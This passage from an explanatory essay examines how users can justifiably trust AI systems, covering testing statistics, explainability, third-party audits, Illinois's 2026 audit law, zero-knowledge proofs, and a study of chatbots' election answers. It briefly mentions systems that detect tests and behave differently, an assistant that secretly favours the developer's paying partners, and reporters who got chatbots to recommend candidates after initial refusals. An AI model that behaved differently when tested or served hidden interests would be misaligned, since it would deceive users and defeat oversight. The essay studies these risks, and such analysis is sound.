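| 3 | Can also see inside it and understand how it makes decisions |

Trusting a tool requires only measuring how it behaves, and someone at level 2 can do that for any task, so level 3 isn't necessary. Looking inside the model is also seldom sufficient. Programmers can trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about a program he had proved correct but not tried.

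Shen admits that testing may take enormous effort in practice. Being able to run a model freely also doesn't provide the correct answers needed to check its outputs. A clinic can feed its system a million photographs of moles, but it can't measure the system's accuracy unless someone has biopsied those moles. The patient is at level 0 or 1, so someone else has to do any testing (see "Verification that others carry out for the user").

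Explanations tend to make people trust AI systems more. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a statistical summary of 90 studies, reports a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. But a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can also increase trust, so this finding doesn't show that the added trust is warranted.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek developed the main philosophical alternative to transparency, first for computer simulations. Computational reliabilism holds that a reliable method justifies belief in its outputs even if the method is opaque. The doctor may believe the classification of the mole because it came from a process that gives valid results most of the time. According to Durán and Pozzi, three sorts of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

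- **Technical performance:** the system's error rates, the quality of its data and the methods used to validate it.
- **Scientific practice:** how well the system and its data reflect accepted theories and principles.
- **Social acceptance:** how its outputs fare when scientists and others debate them and try to replicate them.

They illustrate the value of debate with BenevolentAI, a company whose drug-discovery system identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Without anyone needing to see inside the system, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in certain patients, and the company's team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

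Scientific practice matters because a high test score can be misleading. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Buijsman observes that the network would not qualify as reliable under computational reliabilism, because experts have no reason to think facial structure indicates criminality. A network could get such a score if, for example, the criminals' photographs came from a different source and had different lighting.

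Durán and Pozzi raise two objections to the theory. The first is that a system that diagnoses nearly everyone correctly but tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy still counts as reliable, and it isn't clear that doctors are entitled to keep using it. A single mistake seems a poor reason to stop, because doctors also make mistakes. The second objection, to the definition of reliability, is more serious. A system is reliable if its outputs are valid "more often than not", so one that missed four cancers in ten would qualify. How reliable a system needs to be depends on what the user stands to lose, and that information has to come from outside the theory.

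The other objection is the "tyranny of the few". Users seldom have all the relevant evidence about a system, so they give too much weight to the few facts they have. A clinic that has seen only an accuracy figure will base its whole judgement on that figure. Nobody knows how many different pieces of evidence would prevent this, though it helps that the three sorts of evidence are largely independent.

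Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) make a similar argument about the law in *Beyond Explainability*. They want regulators to focus on validation, meaning ensuring that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, because they consider it more practical than demanding explanations.

### How much a clean test record shows

A long run of correct results is evidence that an AI system's error rate is low, and testers can calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose a system gets a proportion *p* of cases wrong, and each test is an independent random draw from the cases its user will meet. The probability that the system passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a long run without errors is very unlikely if *p* is large.

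By convention, statisticians often rule out any failure rate *p* that would produce *n* tests with no failures less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining value is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

| Error rate to rule out | Error-free tests needed |
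|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.8% | 375 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 |
| 0.008% | 37,500 |

Two of these rows apply to the bookkeeper with the invoice system, whose error-rate thresholds were 0.8% for checking ordinary invoices and 0.008% for checking very large ones. Mistakes found during the test increase the number of tests she needs. With one mistake, she would need about 590 tests to rule out an error rate of 0.8%. She found three mistakes in 1,000 tests. If the true rate were 0.8%, she would find three or fewer only about 4% of the time, so her test was just large enough to rule out that rate.

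For very large invoices, though, 37,500 tests at $4 each would cost her $150,000, three times the loss from the mistake she is worried about. She would do better to check those invoices by hand.

Almost no one can do enough testing to verify how often the rarest failures occur. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal crash roughly once in 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its maker would have to run it for about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Strictly speaking, the maker would have to start again after every update that changed how the car drives.

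### Strange errors

All these figures apply only if the tests resemble the user's own cases. Shen writes that developers of early medical AI often made the mistake of concluding that a model would work at hospital B because it had worked on patients from hospital A. Their tests showed only that it worked on patients like those at hospital A, and hospital B might have different scanners or older patients.

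Even a random sample from the right source can contain too few cases of one kind to estimate the error rate on them. About 6% of the bookkeeper's invoices are handwritten, so a sample of 375 has only about 22. If the system reads all 22 correctly, its error rate on handwritten invoices could still be as high as 13%.

Short tests of people work surprisingly well because examiners already know what people are like. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, which is far too little time to establish a low accident rate by counting accidents. But the examiner can assume that someone who recognises traffic lights in the afternoon won't mistake the moon for one at night.

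Buijsman recounts that Tesla's driving software classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, so cars slowed down in the middle of the highway. No human would make that error. Shen gives another example, an image classifier that used spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. It would probably miss sauce in a picture with no spoon and detect sauce where there was only a spoon. Both systems seem to have learned shortcuts, cues that worked well enough in training but fail elsewhere.

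Strange errors make tests less reliable because testers choose cases that people find hard. A self-driving car might pass thousands of tests in fog, near roadworks and in front of faded signs without anybody thinking to test how it responds to the moon. Testing on a random sample of real journeys avoids this bias, but a modest sample could still miss something as rare as a full moon low over the road. The errors may also happen all at once, unlike those of human drivers, because every car with the same software might brake for the same moon on the same night.

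Some systems can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, so repeating those tests would not have revealed how the cars behaved on the road.

Explanations are most valuable as evidence when the test data share a pattern that hides a model's mistake. If nearly every test picture of chocolate sauce includes a spoon, a classifier can pass thousands of tests by detecting the spoon. A single analysis of which parts of a picture affect its output will show the problem, and the tester can then confirm it with a few pictures of sauce on its own. Shen denies that explanations are necessary but agrees that they can greatly reduce the amount of data needed and help people who haven't fully specified what they want a model to do.

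### Explanations for the person who acts on the output

A doctor who sees an explanation beside each result might also use the system better. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) examine this possibility, taking trust to mean relying on a system with little or no monitoring. They say that explanations foster a user's trust if and only if they justify her belief that the system is trustworthy and, through that belief, lead her to monitor it less.

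Ferrario and Loi doubt that explaining individual results helps doctors trust an AI system. Validation tests already show how reliable the system is, and an explanation of one result adds little to them. A doctor who studies the explanation of each result is also monitoring the system, which they treat as the opposite of trust. Developers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but Ferrario and Loi hold that a doctor then needs to know only how well the improved system performs.

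Ferrario and Loi find a better role for explanations in justifying a patient's trust in a doctor and an AI system working together. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer. The dermatologist hesitates because the system is more accurate on average than doctors with his level of experience. He asks for an explanation, which shows that the parts of the image that most influenced the system are far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. The explanation makes the pair more reliable, though not the system itself, so the patient has more reason to trust them together. They conclude that the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users not to trust AI fully.

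They present this as a sketch that needs empirical research, and the studies Buijsman reviews have mixed results. In one by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They scored 55.5% on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who each evaluated 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

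An employer can't tell from an AI system's accuracy alone how good the decisions made with it will be. The most common explanations show which inputs mattered, or how a different input would have changed the output. In most of the studies, people who saw these explanations did little or no better than people who saw only the output. In a few studies, explanations designed to make the answers to a particular task easier to check did reduce over-reliance. In another study, by Spatola, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers either with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations kept relying on it just as much after its answers got worse.

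Buijsman takes these results as a reason to expect good explanations to help. That seems fair, though the successes are few and the explanations were tailor-made. The evidence also comes from testing. Researchers tested recruiters and systems together and learned that a better system could produce worse hiring. A clinic could test in the same way whether highlighted images help its own doctors.

### AlphaFold2 and trust in science

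Scientists routinely rely on methods and results they can't check, so science is a good place to ask whether people can justifiably rely on opaque systems. Koskinen's *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* starts from a popular view that scientists manage this by trusting one another. A physicist who uses a colleague's calculation trusts the colleague, who can take responsibility for it, and universities and journals help to maintain such trust. An AI application can't take responsibility, so scientists can only rely on it rather than trust it. Koskinen calls this reliance blind because the application may stay opaque forever.

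Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample. AlphaFold2 is a Google DeepMind neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of amino acids that make it up. Ortmann argues that scientists who rely on an opaque system need it to be reliable but don't need to trust it. The paper holds that researchers must have convincingly established the system's reliability for the context at hand, and that the evaluators must be trustworthy.

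AlphaFold2 had unusually good tests. The organisers of a contest called CASP give competitors the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have determined by experiment but not yet published, so the competing programs can't have learned the answers in training. AlphaFold2 won the 2020 contest by a wide margin.

The contest still requires trust between scientists, since somebody has to keep the answers secret and score the entries honestly. Ortmann allows for this, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. They still disagree about what a responsible scientist has to vouch for. Nobody can vouch for everything the network picked up in training, but the organisers of CASP can vouch for its performance. Peters takes a position between them, agreeing with Koskinen that science requires trust between people but denying that opacity prevents people from taking responsibility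 for what an AI system does. Peters also says Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. For instance, a chemist may get an idea from a hunch she can't explain and still take responsibility for the result after repeating the experiment.

Ortmann seems to be right about a biologist who wants the likely shape of an ordinary protein. The tests closely resemble her task, and she can check an important prediction with an experiment. Another biologist might want to know whether changing a single amino acid will make a protein fall apart. AlphaFold2's makers warned that they had not validated it for that purpose, so its success at CASP would give him little reason to trust it, and relying on it anyway could fairly be called "blind."

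### Letting the trust domain decide

The two biologists use the same opaque network, but only one of them has the evidence she needs. This suggests that the choice between tests and explanations depends on the user's trust domain. Tests may be enough for frequent behaviour whose success someone can observe fairly soon, such as reading the amounts on invoices or predicting the shapes of ordinary proteins, but may not be enough for rare events, hidden effects or the reasons for a decision.

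The rate of rare events, such as fatal crashes, is hard to establish by testing because it takes so many trials. An explanation might uncover a particular danger, but it won't establish a rate of one in 100 million either. Carmakers can depend less on such evidence, for example by adding a second sensor that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

When a system's effects are hidden, nobody sees the result. A bank learns which of its borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't count its wrongful refusals. It could find out by lending to a random sample of the people its model rejects, though it would lose money on some of those loans. If a user worries that a chatbot is passing on her messages, somebody would have to inspect where the data go, because an explanation of the chatbot's answers wouldn't help.

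Some people need to know the reasons for a decision. An applicant who wants to challenge a refusal would get no grounds for doing so from the system's error rate, even if it were 0.1%. Buijsman points out that a person can accept all the facts in her file and still dispute the reasoning that led from them to the decision. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why the decision is correct would serve her best, which they distinguish from openness about the algorithm's inner workings. For example, it might help her to learn that her debts exceed half her income, but a diagram of a neural network would not help.

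Buijsman concludes that people need an explanation of the decision, and that an opaque system can assist if a human can explain the decision without referring to the system. For example, a loan officer could use one to spot missing documents, then decide based on income and debts. If the system recommends refusal and the officer merely approves the recommendation, she cannot explain the decision.

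The best objection to letting the trust domain decide is that a user can't tell whether tests are enough unless she already understands something about how the system works. Advising the bookkeeper to repeat her test when a supplier redesigns its invoices, for example, assumes that the layout may affect the system and that the day of the week does not. If she were testing a human clerk, she could rely on common sense about what makes invoices hard to read, but strange errors show that this doesn't carry over to AI. Tesla's customers would have counted stopping for traffic lights among the car's most frequent and observable behaviours, yet they had no reason to check whether it would mistake the moon for a traffic light.

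The bookkeeper's random checks of one invoice in twenty are a partial answer, because they will eventually reveal a rise in errors, whatever caused it, but only after a delay. If the error rate jumps to 10%, an average of 200 invoices will go through before she checks a wrong one, and the system will have made about 20 wrong payments. At $500 each, that is $10,000, which a large company can absorb.

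At the same error rate, a clinic that checked one diagnosis in twenty would misdiagnose about 20 patients before it noticed. Tests and sampling would not be enough for the clinic, even though it makes diagnoses often and biopsies can eventually show which were wrong. The objection therefore holds wherever the user can't accept the mistakes that happen before sampling reveals a problem. Before the clinic replaces its camera, it has good reason to find out whether the system responds to the lighting as well as to the mole.

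## Verification that others carry out for the user

A patient can't test the AI system that classified her mole as harmless. If she had to verify the system herself, she could never reasonably rely on it, and the same is true of most people who use AI. People already let others verify things for them. For example, a passenger boards a plane without inspecting the wings because engineers have inspected them.

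Delegated verification is verification that developers, auditors, regulators or other experts carry out for the user. It can make a user "able to verify" a system, but it leaves her with some checking of her own. She doesn't need to know how to measure an error rate. She does need answers to questions like these:

- Did somebody test the behaviour she depends on, for instance on skin like hers?
- Did they test the version that her clinic uses?
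- Are they competent, and what would they lose by getting it wrong?
- If the system began to fail, would anyone notice and tell her?

Her doctor could probably answer most of these in ten minutes if the manufacturer had published the information.

### Engineers who stand behind their work

Nickel, in *Trust in engineering*, describes trust in engineers as linear but indirect. People rely directly on a bridge or a heart monitor, and they presume that engineers they will never meet designed it with care. Nickel's account of entitlement (see "How the purposes of use set the domain") explains why people get angry when an artefact fails, and the account of indirect trust adds that the engineers have to answer for the failure.

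In 1907 the first Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction, killing dozens of workers. Most of the blame fell on the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper. He had extended a type of bridge design beyond its earlier uses without enough testing, and he was out of touch with the people on site, who could see growing signs of strain. The collapse damaged public confidence in the engineering profession. After a second disaster at the same site, Canadian engineers started a ceremony at which many newly certified engineers still pledge responsibility to society and receive a ring as a reminder.

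The ring may well make engineers more careful, but it gives anyone crossing a bridge only weak evidence that the bridge is safe. A pledge would not have revealed that Cooper's design needed more testing. The useful evidence was on the building site, but nobody stopped the work in time. Someone judging an AI developer could ask whether employees who notice a fault can get someone to listen.

More parties share responsibility for a product now than in Cooper's day. Nickel observes that after Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the collapse of a bridge in Genoa, the public distrusted companies and government oversight bodies, sometimes instead of engineers. He attributes the change partly to governments taking on more responsibility for technological risks and partly to the growth of auditing. A manufacturer, a clinic and a regulator therefore share responsibility for the patient's result, but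 it may be hard to say which of them should have caught a mistake.

Nickel suggests two conditions for well-grounded trust in an automated system, as hypotheses for discussion:

- If the user knew the reasons that influenced the system and thought them over, she would find them relevant and strong from the point of view of her own interests.
- She has seen the system do the task adequately, or has other support for expecting it to, such as the judgement of her peers or the designers' commitment to take her interests into account.

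The second condition allows other people to supply the evidence. In Nickel's example, a recruiter considers using AI to filter job applications, and a trusted colleague reports that it has improved the quality and diversity of candidates. But the filter ignores sex, age and name. A recruiter who thinks fairness requires affirmative action could object to it despite the colleague's recommendation, because it fails the first condition.

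The second condition seems too easy to meet. A manufacturer may be sincerely committed to the patient's interests and still make a system that is bad at recognising melanoma, and a colleague's praise may rest on a few weeks of good results. Nickel concludes from these conditions that engineers have a duty not to deceive people about the grounds for trust, and that they may have to give users information that helps them meet the conditions.

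Nickel has proposed extending informed consent to technology. Just as a patient learns the risks and benefits of surgery before consenting to it, a user would learn the reasons for trusting a technology. The proposal applies to any technology that could affect the user significantly and that she is in a position to choose, and Nickel doesn't think of it primarily as a legal rule. The maker of a mole classifier, for example, could say how many moles it tested the system on, whose moles they were, and who counted the errors.

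Nickel considers only users' reasonable aims, so a credit-scoring company would not owe a landlord evidence about whether its scores predict who will look after a flat, though it could warn landlords that it has no such evidence. Consent also does little for people who have no choice, such as a loan applicant with only one local bank, or for people who can't interpret the information they are given. A leaflet of error rates helps a patient only if someone she trusts can tell her whether the rates are good.

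### Trusting an assistant and its developer

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that a user has two things to trust, the assistant and the company that develops it. (All six worked for Google DeepMind or Google Research.) In their view, both must be competent and aligned with the user's values and interests. A competent assistant can do what it is supposed to do. Building an assistant that is both competent and aligned requires a developer with the necessary skill and with suitable motives and commitments.

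An AI system or its developer can fail the user even when the other seems fine. A well-meaning company might train a medical assistant on a forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses, and the assistant's advice could be convincing but unsafe. Or a very capable assistant might book a traveller's holiday with airlines and hotels that have paid its developer for priority. The traveller would get a real flight and a decent room, and she could test the assistant for years without finding anything wrong, because the evidence is in the developer's contracts.

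Manzini and colleagues want evidence at three levels. Developers should design assistants safely and study how people interact with them. They should also show how they run their organisations, for example by publishing documentation and having models tested by teams who didn't build them. But companies have commercial aims and legitimate secrets, so outsiders such as regulators and auditors have to check too. These outsiders then face the problem of "many hands", where one company builds a model, another turns it into an assistant, and each can say that the other should have prevented a failure. The paper also notes that companies can improve their reputations at once by signing up to ethical commitments, and often face few consequences for breaking them.

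Sharing the user's values is a lot to ask of a developer. The patient can accept a manufacturer that cares mainly about profit if it reports its error rates honestly and keeps her photographs private. She and her advisers can concentrate on the behaviours in her trust domain where the company would gain by failing her.

### Institutions with the power to punish

Many people are affected by AI that they didn't choose and don't know is there. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that the public can't judge each system they encounter, because there are too many and judging them takes expertise. Public trust has to rest on what they call AI as an institution, meaning the rules organisations must follow and the resources for enforcing them.

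The idea that others can verify a system for the user comes from sociology. Hospital patients usually take someone in a white coat for a doctor without looking up her qualifications, because they assume that a system of licences and penalties would stop an impostor. The rules lose their authority if people who break them go unpunished. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public needs expert auditors who can examine an AI system and enforce their decisions about it. Documentation should be written for those auditors, since few citizens could interpret it.

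Knowles and Richards go further and suggest that explaining an AI's workings to the public would erode trust, because it implies that people must judge the system for themselves. This seems too strong. An applicant who has been refused a loan needs to know the reasons so she can contest the refusal, even if the explanation lowers her trust in AI. They do accept that the public should be able to challenge an AI, and they expect lawsuits to build a useful body of precedent.

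Their theory mainly explains how public trust grows, which can happen without good grounds. For example, a regulator with an active press office could reassure the public while missing most faults. Product withdrawals and fines are better evidence because they are hard to fake and anyone can read about them. Still, if a regulator has never fined anyone, the companies it supervises may be excellent, or it may not be checking them.

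### The regress objection

A sceptic can reply that all this only moves the trust somewhere else:

1. The patient can't verify the system, so she relies on an auditor.
2. This is reasonable only if she has good evidence that the auditor is competent and honest.
3. She can't verify that either, so she relies on whoever accredits auditors.
4. The same question arises about the accrediting body, and about anyone who vouches for it.

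Having others verify a system for its users is an old practice. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, points out that no buyer could understand a complex product alone, so official evaluation schemes for secure computer systems provide structured evidence from third parties instead. A sceptic can accept that and still ask why buyers should believe the third parties. There are four common replies.

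**Independence.** An auditor with no stake in the product has less reason to lie about it, and two auditors should find more faults than one. Suppose an auditor misses 20 out of 100 serious faults. If a second auditor misses faults at the same rate and for unrelated reasons, only about 4 will get past both. But if the first auditor missed 15 of the 20 because the developer's documents left them out, and the second worked from the same documents, about 15 will get past both. The user should therefore ask where an auditor's information came from as well as who paid for the audit.

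**Liability.** Dykstra notes that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned, can testify and can face sanctions. An AI agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless people design the surrounding system to assign responsibility, so having one AI audit another doesn't provide this kind of assurance. Penalties deter lenient audits only if someone can discover the leniency and the penalty is large enough. If a lenient report would win an auditor $2 million of further business and has a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty must exceed $40 million for the expected loss to outweigh the gain.

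An auditor's **track record** is a good guide to how well it judges common behaviour, but a poor guide to how well it judges the risk of disasters. If an auditor said that a classifier misses 2% of melanomas, later biopsies will show whether that was about right. But if an auditor has approved 50 systems without a catastrophe, up to 6% of the systems it approves could still be catastrophic, by the calculation for error-free tests (see "Whether test results are enough or users need explanations").

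**Public evidence.** If a company publishes its evidence, one competent person can expose a fault, provided others listen. The patient doesn't have to know in advance who that person will be. This differs from the regress, in which every link in the chain must hold. However, everyone may assume that someone else has checked the evidence, and companies have reasons to keep models and medical records secret.

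Some trust always remains, but a patient doesn't have to justify it from nothing. She can't judge a neural network, but she can find out whether an auditor's last five reports proved accurate, and she already depends on courts and journalists for much else. Delegating verification is worthwhile when it replaces a question she can't answer with one that she, or someone close to her, can, but it achieves nothing if she learns only the auditor's name.

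### The 2020 proposals for verifiable claims

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, tried to make more of this evidence available. The contributors came from OpenAI, Google, universities and research institutes. They observed that companies had published many ethical principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether the companies followed them. They wrote that airline passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety.

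The report defines a verifiable claim as a statement that could be false and whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and argument. "We delete every uploaded document within 24 hours" qualifies because an inspector could disprove it by finding an older document on the company's servers, while "We take your privacy seriously" hardly does. Some important claims can't be verified, according to the report.

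Its ten recommendations fall into three groups:

- **Institutions:** research into third-party auditing, exercises in which testers try to make a system misbehave, rewards for people who report bias and safety flaws, and more sharing of information about incidents.
- **Software:** records that let investigators reconstruct what a system did, research into interpreting models, and tools for protecting privacy.
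- **Hardware:** secure chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding of computing power for academics.

The proposal on auditing was only for a task force to research how to conduct and pay for audits. A year later, Knowles and Richards found that companies' AI documentation was mostly voluntary and not written for outside auditors. In 2026 one American state passed a law that will require large developers to report serious incidents and, later, commission audits, turning two of the institutional proposals into legal duties. Progress on verifying ordinary product claims has been slower. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) points out that performance reports and model cards (short documents describing a model) still rely largely on what companies say about themselves.

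### Where audits stand in December 2026

Illinois is the first American state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced AI models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits begin a year later. The audits apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

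Several provisions address the regress objection:

- The auditor must have demonstrated competence in the safety of such models.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.
- The lead auditor must sign the report, which has to describe the methods and any conflicts of interest.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

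The Act also protects employees who raise safety concerns. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The state can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For any company the audit rule covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. People harmed by a violation can't sue under the Act.

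*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether companies comply with their own published plans for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident, such as a cyberattack or an attack with a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Akerman, another law firm, wrote before the signing that the measure does not let Illinois say which models or outputs are good or bad. An audit could therefore find that a company had followed its plan perfectly while its chatbot gave thousands of people the wrong dose of a medicine. These audits matter to everybody's safety, but a clean report covers very little of the patient's trust domain.

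The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The auditors are to monitor model safety, but the announced dates don't include one for publishing their findings, and without publication users would know only that an auditor exists.

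### Proving which model ran

When a company runs its model on its own servers, even an excellent audit can't show outsiders that the model being served is the one the auditor examined. The company might test an expensive model and then serve a cheaper one to save money. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, can rule this out. They let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

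Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. A citizen can prove that she qualifies without disclosing her income. In general, the prover shows that she knows a secret *w* for which

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

Here *C* is a computation expressed as additions and multiplications, *x* is the public input (the $30,000 limit), *w* is her income and *y* is the result ("qualifies"). Neural networks also contain other steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. For those, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a precomputed table. Someone without a valid *w* has a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

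For an AI model, *w* is the set of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. A tiny mole classifier might take two measurements, multiply each by a secret weight and add the results. If the measurements are 4 and 1 and the weights are 3 and 2, the score is 14. But weights of 2 and 6 also give 14, so a proof that *some* weights produce this score would give almost no evidence of which model ran.

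The company therefore has to commit to its weights first. It publishes a short code computed from them, which works like a sealed envelope: it hides the weights, but the company can't change them later without detection. An auditor who tests the model records the same code. The clinic's software can then demand, with every result, a proof that the weights behind that code produced it. The proof covers less than the patient might hope:

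| What the patient wants to know | Does the proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the committed model process this photograph and return "harmless"? | Yes |
| Is this the model that the auditor tested? | Yes, if the auditor recorded the same code |
| Is the mole harmless? | No |
| Does the model work on skin like hers? | No, though another proof could show its score on a stated set of photographs |
| Is the photograph in focus, and is it of her mole? | No |
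| Has anyone passed her photograph on? | No |

The proof removes the secret substitution of another model from her trust domain, because a program now checks for it every time. She still depends on the checking program, much as readers of Lean proofs depend on the kernel. Most research so far has been on this final stage, when a finished model produces an output. Scaramuzza and colleagues found much less on proving that a company prepared its data and trained the model as it said.

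### A test of chatbots on voting questions

An argument before the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed why it matters which system the testers examined. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a study of how seven AI services answer voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took the wording of their questions from popular Google searches and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

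In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Error rates differed between chatbots, so the average is of little use to somebody who uses only one. Anthropic's Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and OpenAI's ChatGPT in one in ten.

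National Public Radio covered the findings in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), includes Anthropic's objection. The researchers had done part of their work through an API, an interface for programmers, and Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had checked the API's answers against the website's and found them comparable.

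If that comparison was sound, it largely answers the objection. But it was internal, so a voter has to take the nonprofit's word for it, just as she has to take Anthropic's word that the safeguards might have made a difference. Either side could help her by asking both versions the same questions on the same day and publishing all the answers. Even then, the result would soon be out of date. Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on the website to improve how it responds to requests for voting advice.

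A zero-knowledge proof about the weights wouldn't resolve such a dispute, because the same weights can give different answers with different instructions or search results. The company would have to commit to all of these, and the proof still wouldn't show that a deadline was correct.

NPR also ran a test in which reporters posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five declined at first, but four supplied lists after a few more prompts, which often said that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a good reason not to use the test to estimate how often chatbots recommend candidates, but it is a poor defence of a rule meant to prevent all recommendations, because real voters are sometimes in a hurry too.

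The services refused, returned an error or gave no answer 32% of the time when asked voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter in Arizona who asks in Spanish therefore can't rely on a test of the English answers, even if the testers used the same website.

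## AI systems with many uses, and systems that act for the user

A voter who asks a chatbot about a registration deadline may then ask it for a translation, a recipe and help with a spreadsheet. The chatbot is a general-purpose system, meaning its makers offer it for many uses that nobody lists in advance. A trust domain depends on a purpose, so a tester who doesn't know what the voter will ask next can't be sure what to test.

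### A domain for each use or a core for every use

In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, the philosophers Heersmink, de Rooij and two colleagues call language models multifunctional cognitive artifacts, objects that help people with many kinds of mental task. A smartphone also has many functions, but mainly because it runs many apps, and its owner can trust the calendar while doubting the map. A language model is a single application that translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions about history, all in the same fluent prose. In March 2023 one of the four asked Google Search and ChatGPT when the Mona Lisa was painted. Google's answer was 1503 and ChatGPT's was 1802.

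One way to handle such a system is to treat each use as a separate product and work out a trust domain for each (see "How the purposes of use set the domain"). This is precise, because good translations then don't count as evidence that the system dates paintings correctly. But nobody can test uses that users haven't thought of yet, and purposes change in the middle of a conversation. Within ten minutes, a tenant might ask a chatbot how much notice she has to give, have it write to her landlord, and then ask whether he can keep her deposit. Each request has its own trust domain, and she is unlikely to stop and work out any of them.

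The alternative is to look for behaviour that every use requires, which developers and auditors could verify once for everybody. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take on the work of scientists, journalists, teachers and companions, among others. They propose three properties for all such systems: demonstrable competence, falsifiability (roughly, that people can test a system's claims and show when they are wrong) and behaviour that would count as intellectually virtuous.

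Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, give a more detailed list. They assume that the system is accurate and add three conditions:

- **Epistemic humility:** the system makes the limits of its competence clear when the user is deciding whether to rely on it, tells her what to do about them, and keeps to this when she asks "Are you sure?"
- **Epistemic access:** she can find out which evidence supports which claim and why the system selected it, and she can challenge the answer.
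- **Resistance to epistemic injustice:** the system treats her, and other people whom the answer affects, as credible sources of knowledge, for instance about their own experience.

A system needs all three, and more of one can't make up for a lack of another. Humility is also separate from accuracy. A chatbot that invents a court case but marks it as unverified has shown humility, and a chatbot can lack humility even when its answer is correct if it states that answer with too much certainty.

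These are good things to want from a chatbot, but they do not quite form a core. If the core contains only what belongs to the trust domain for every use, adding a use can shrink it but never enlarge it. A novelist who wants a plausible menu for a 1920s hotel does not need warnings about uncertainty, and a programmer who will run code immediately may prefer a guess to a refusal. Keeping the user's messages private is closer to a universal need.

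Karnatak and her co-authors avoid part of this problem by limiting their framework to work where AI shapes what people believe, such as law and medicine. They also judge each output in relation to a particular user. A citation may be all a lawyer needs to check a claim but be useless to her client. Whether a system meets the framework's general conditions therefore depends on who is using it and for what.

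A core set of checks seems most useful for dividing the work. Auditors can test how a chatbot protects privacy and handles uncertainty before they know what a tenant will ask, but someone still has to test how well it answers questions about tenancy law.

### How often models guess

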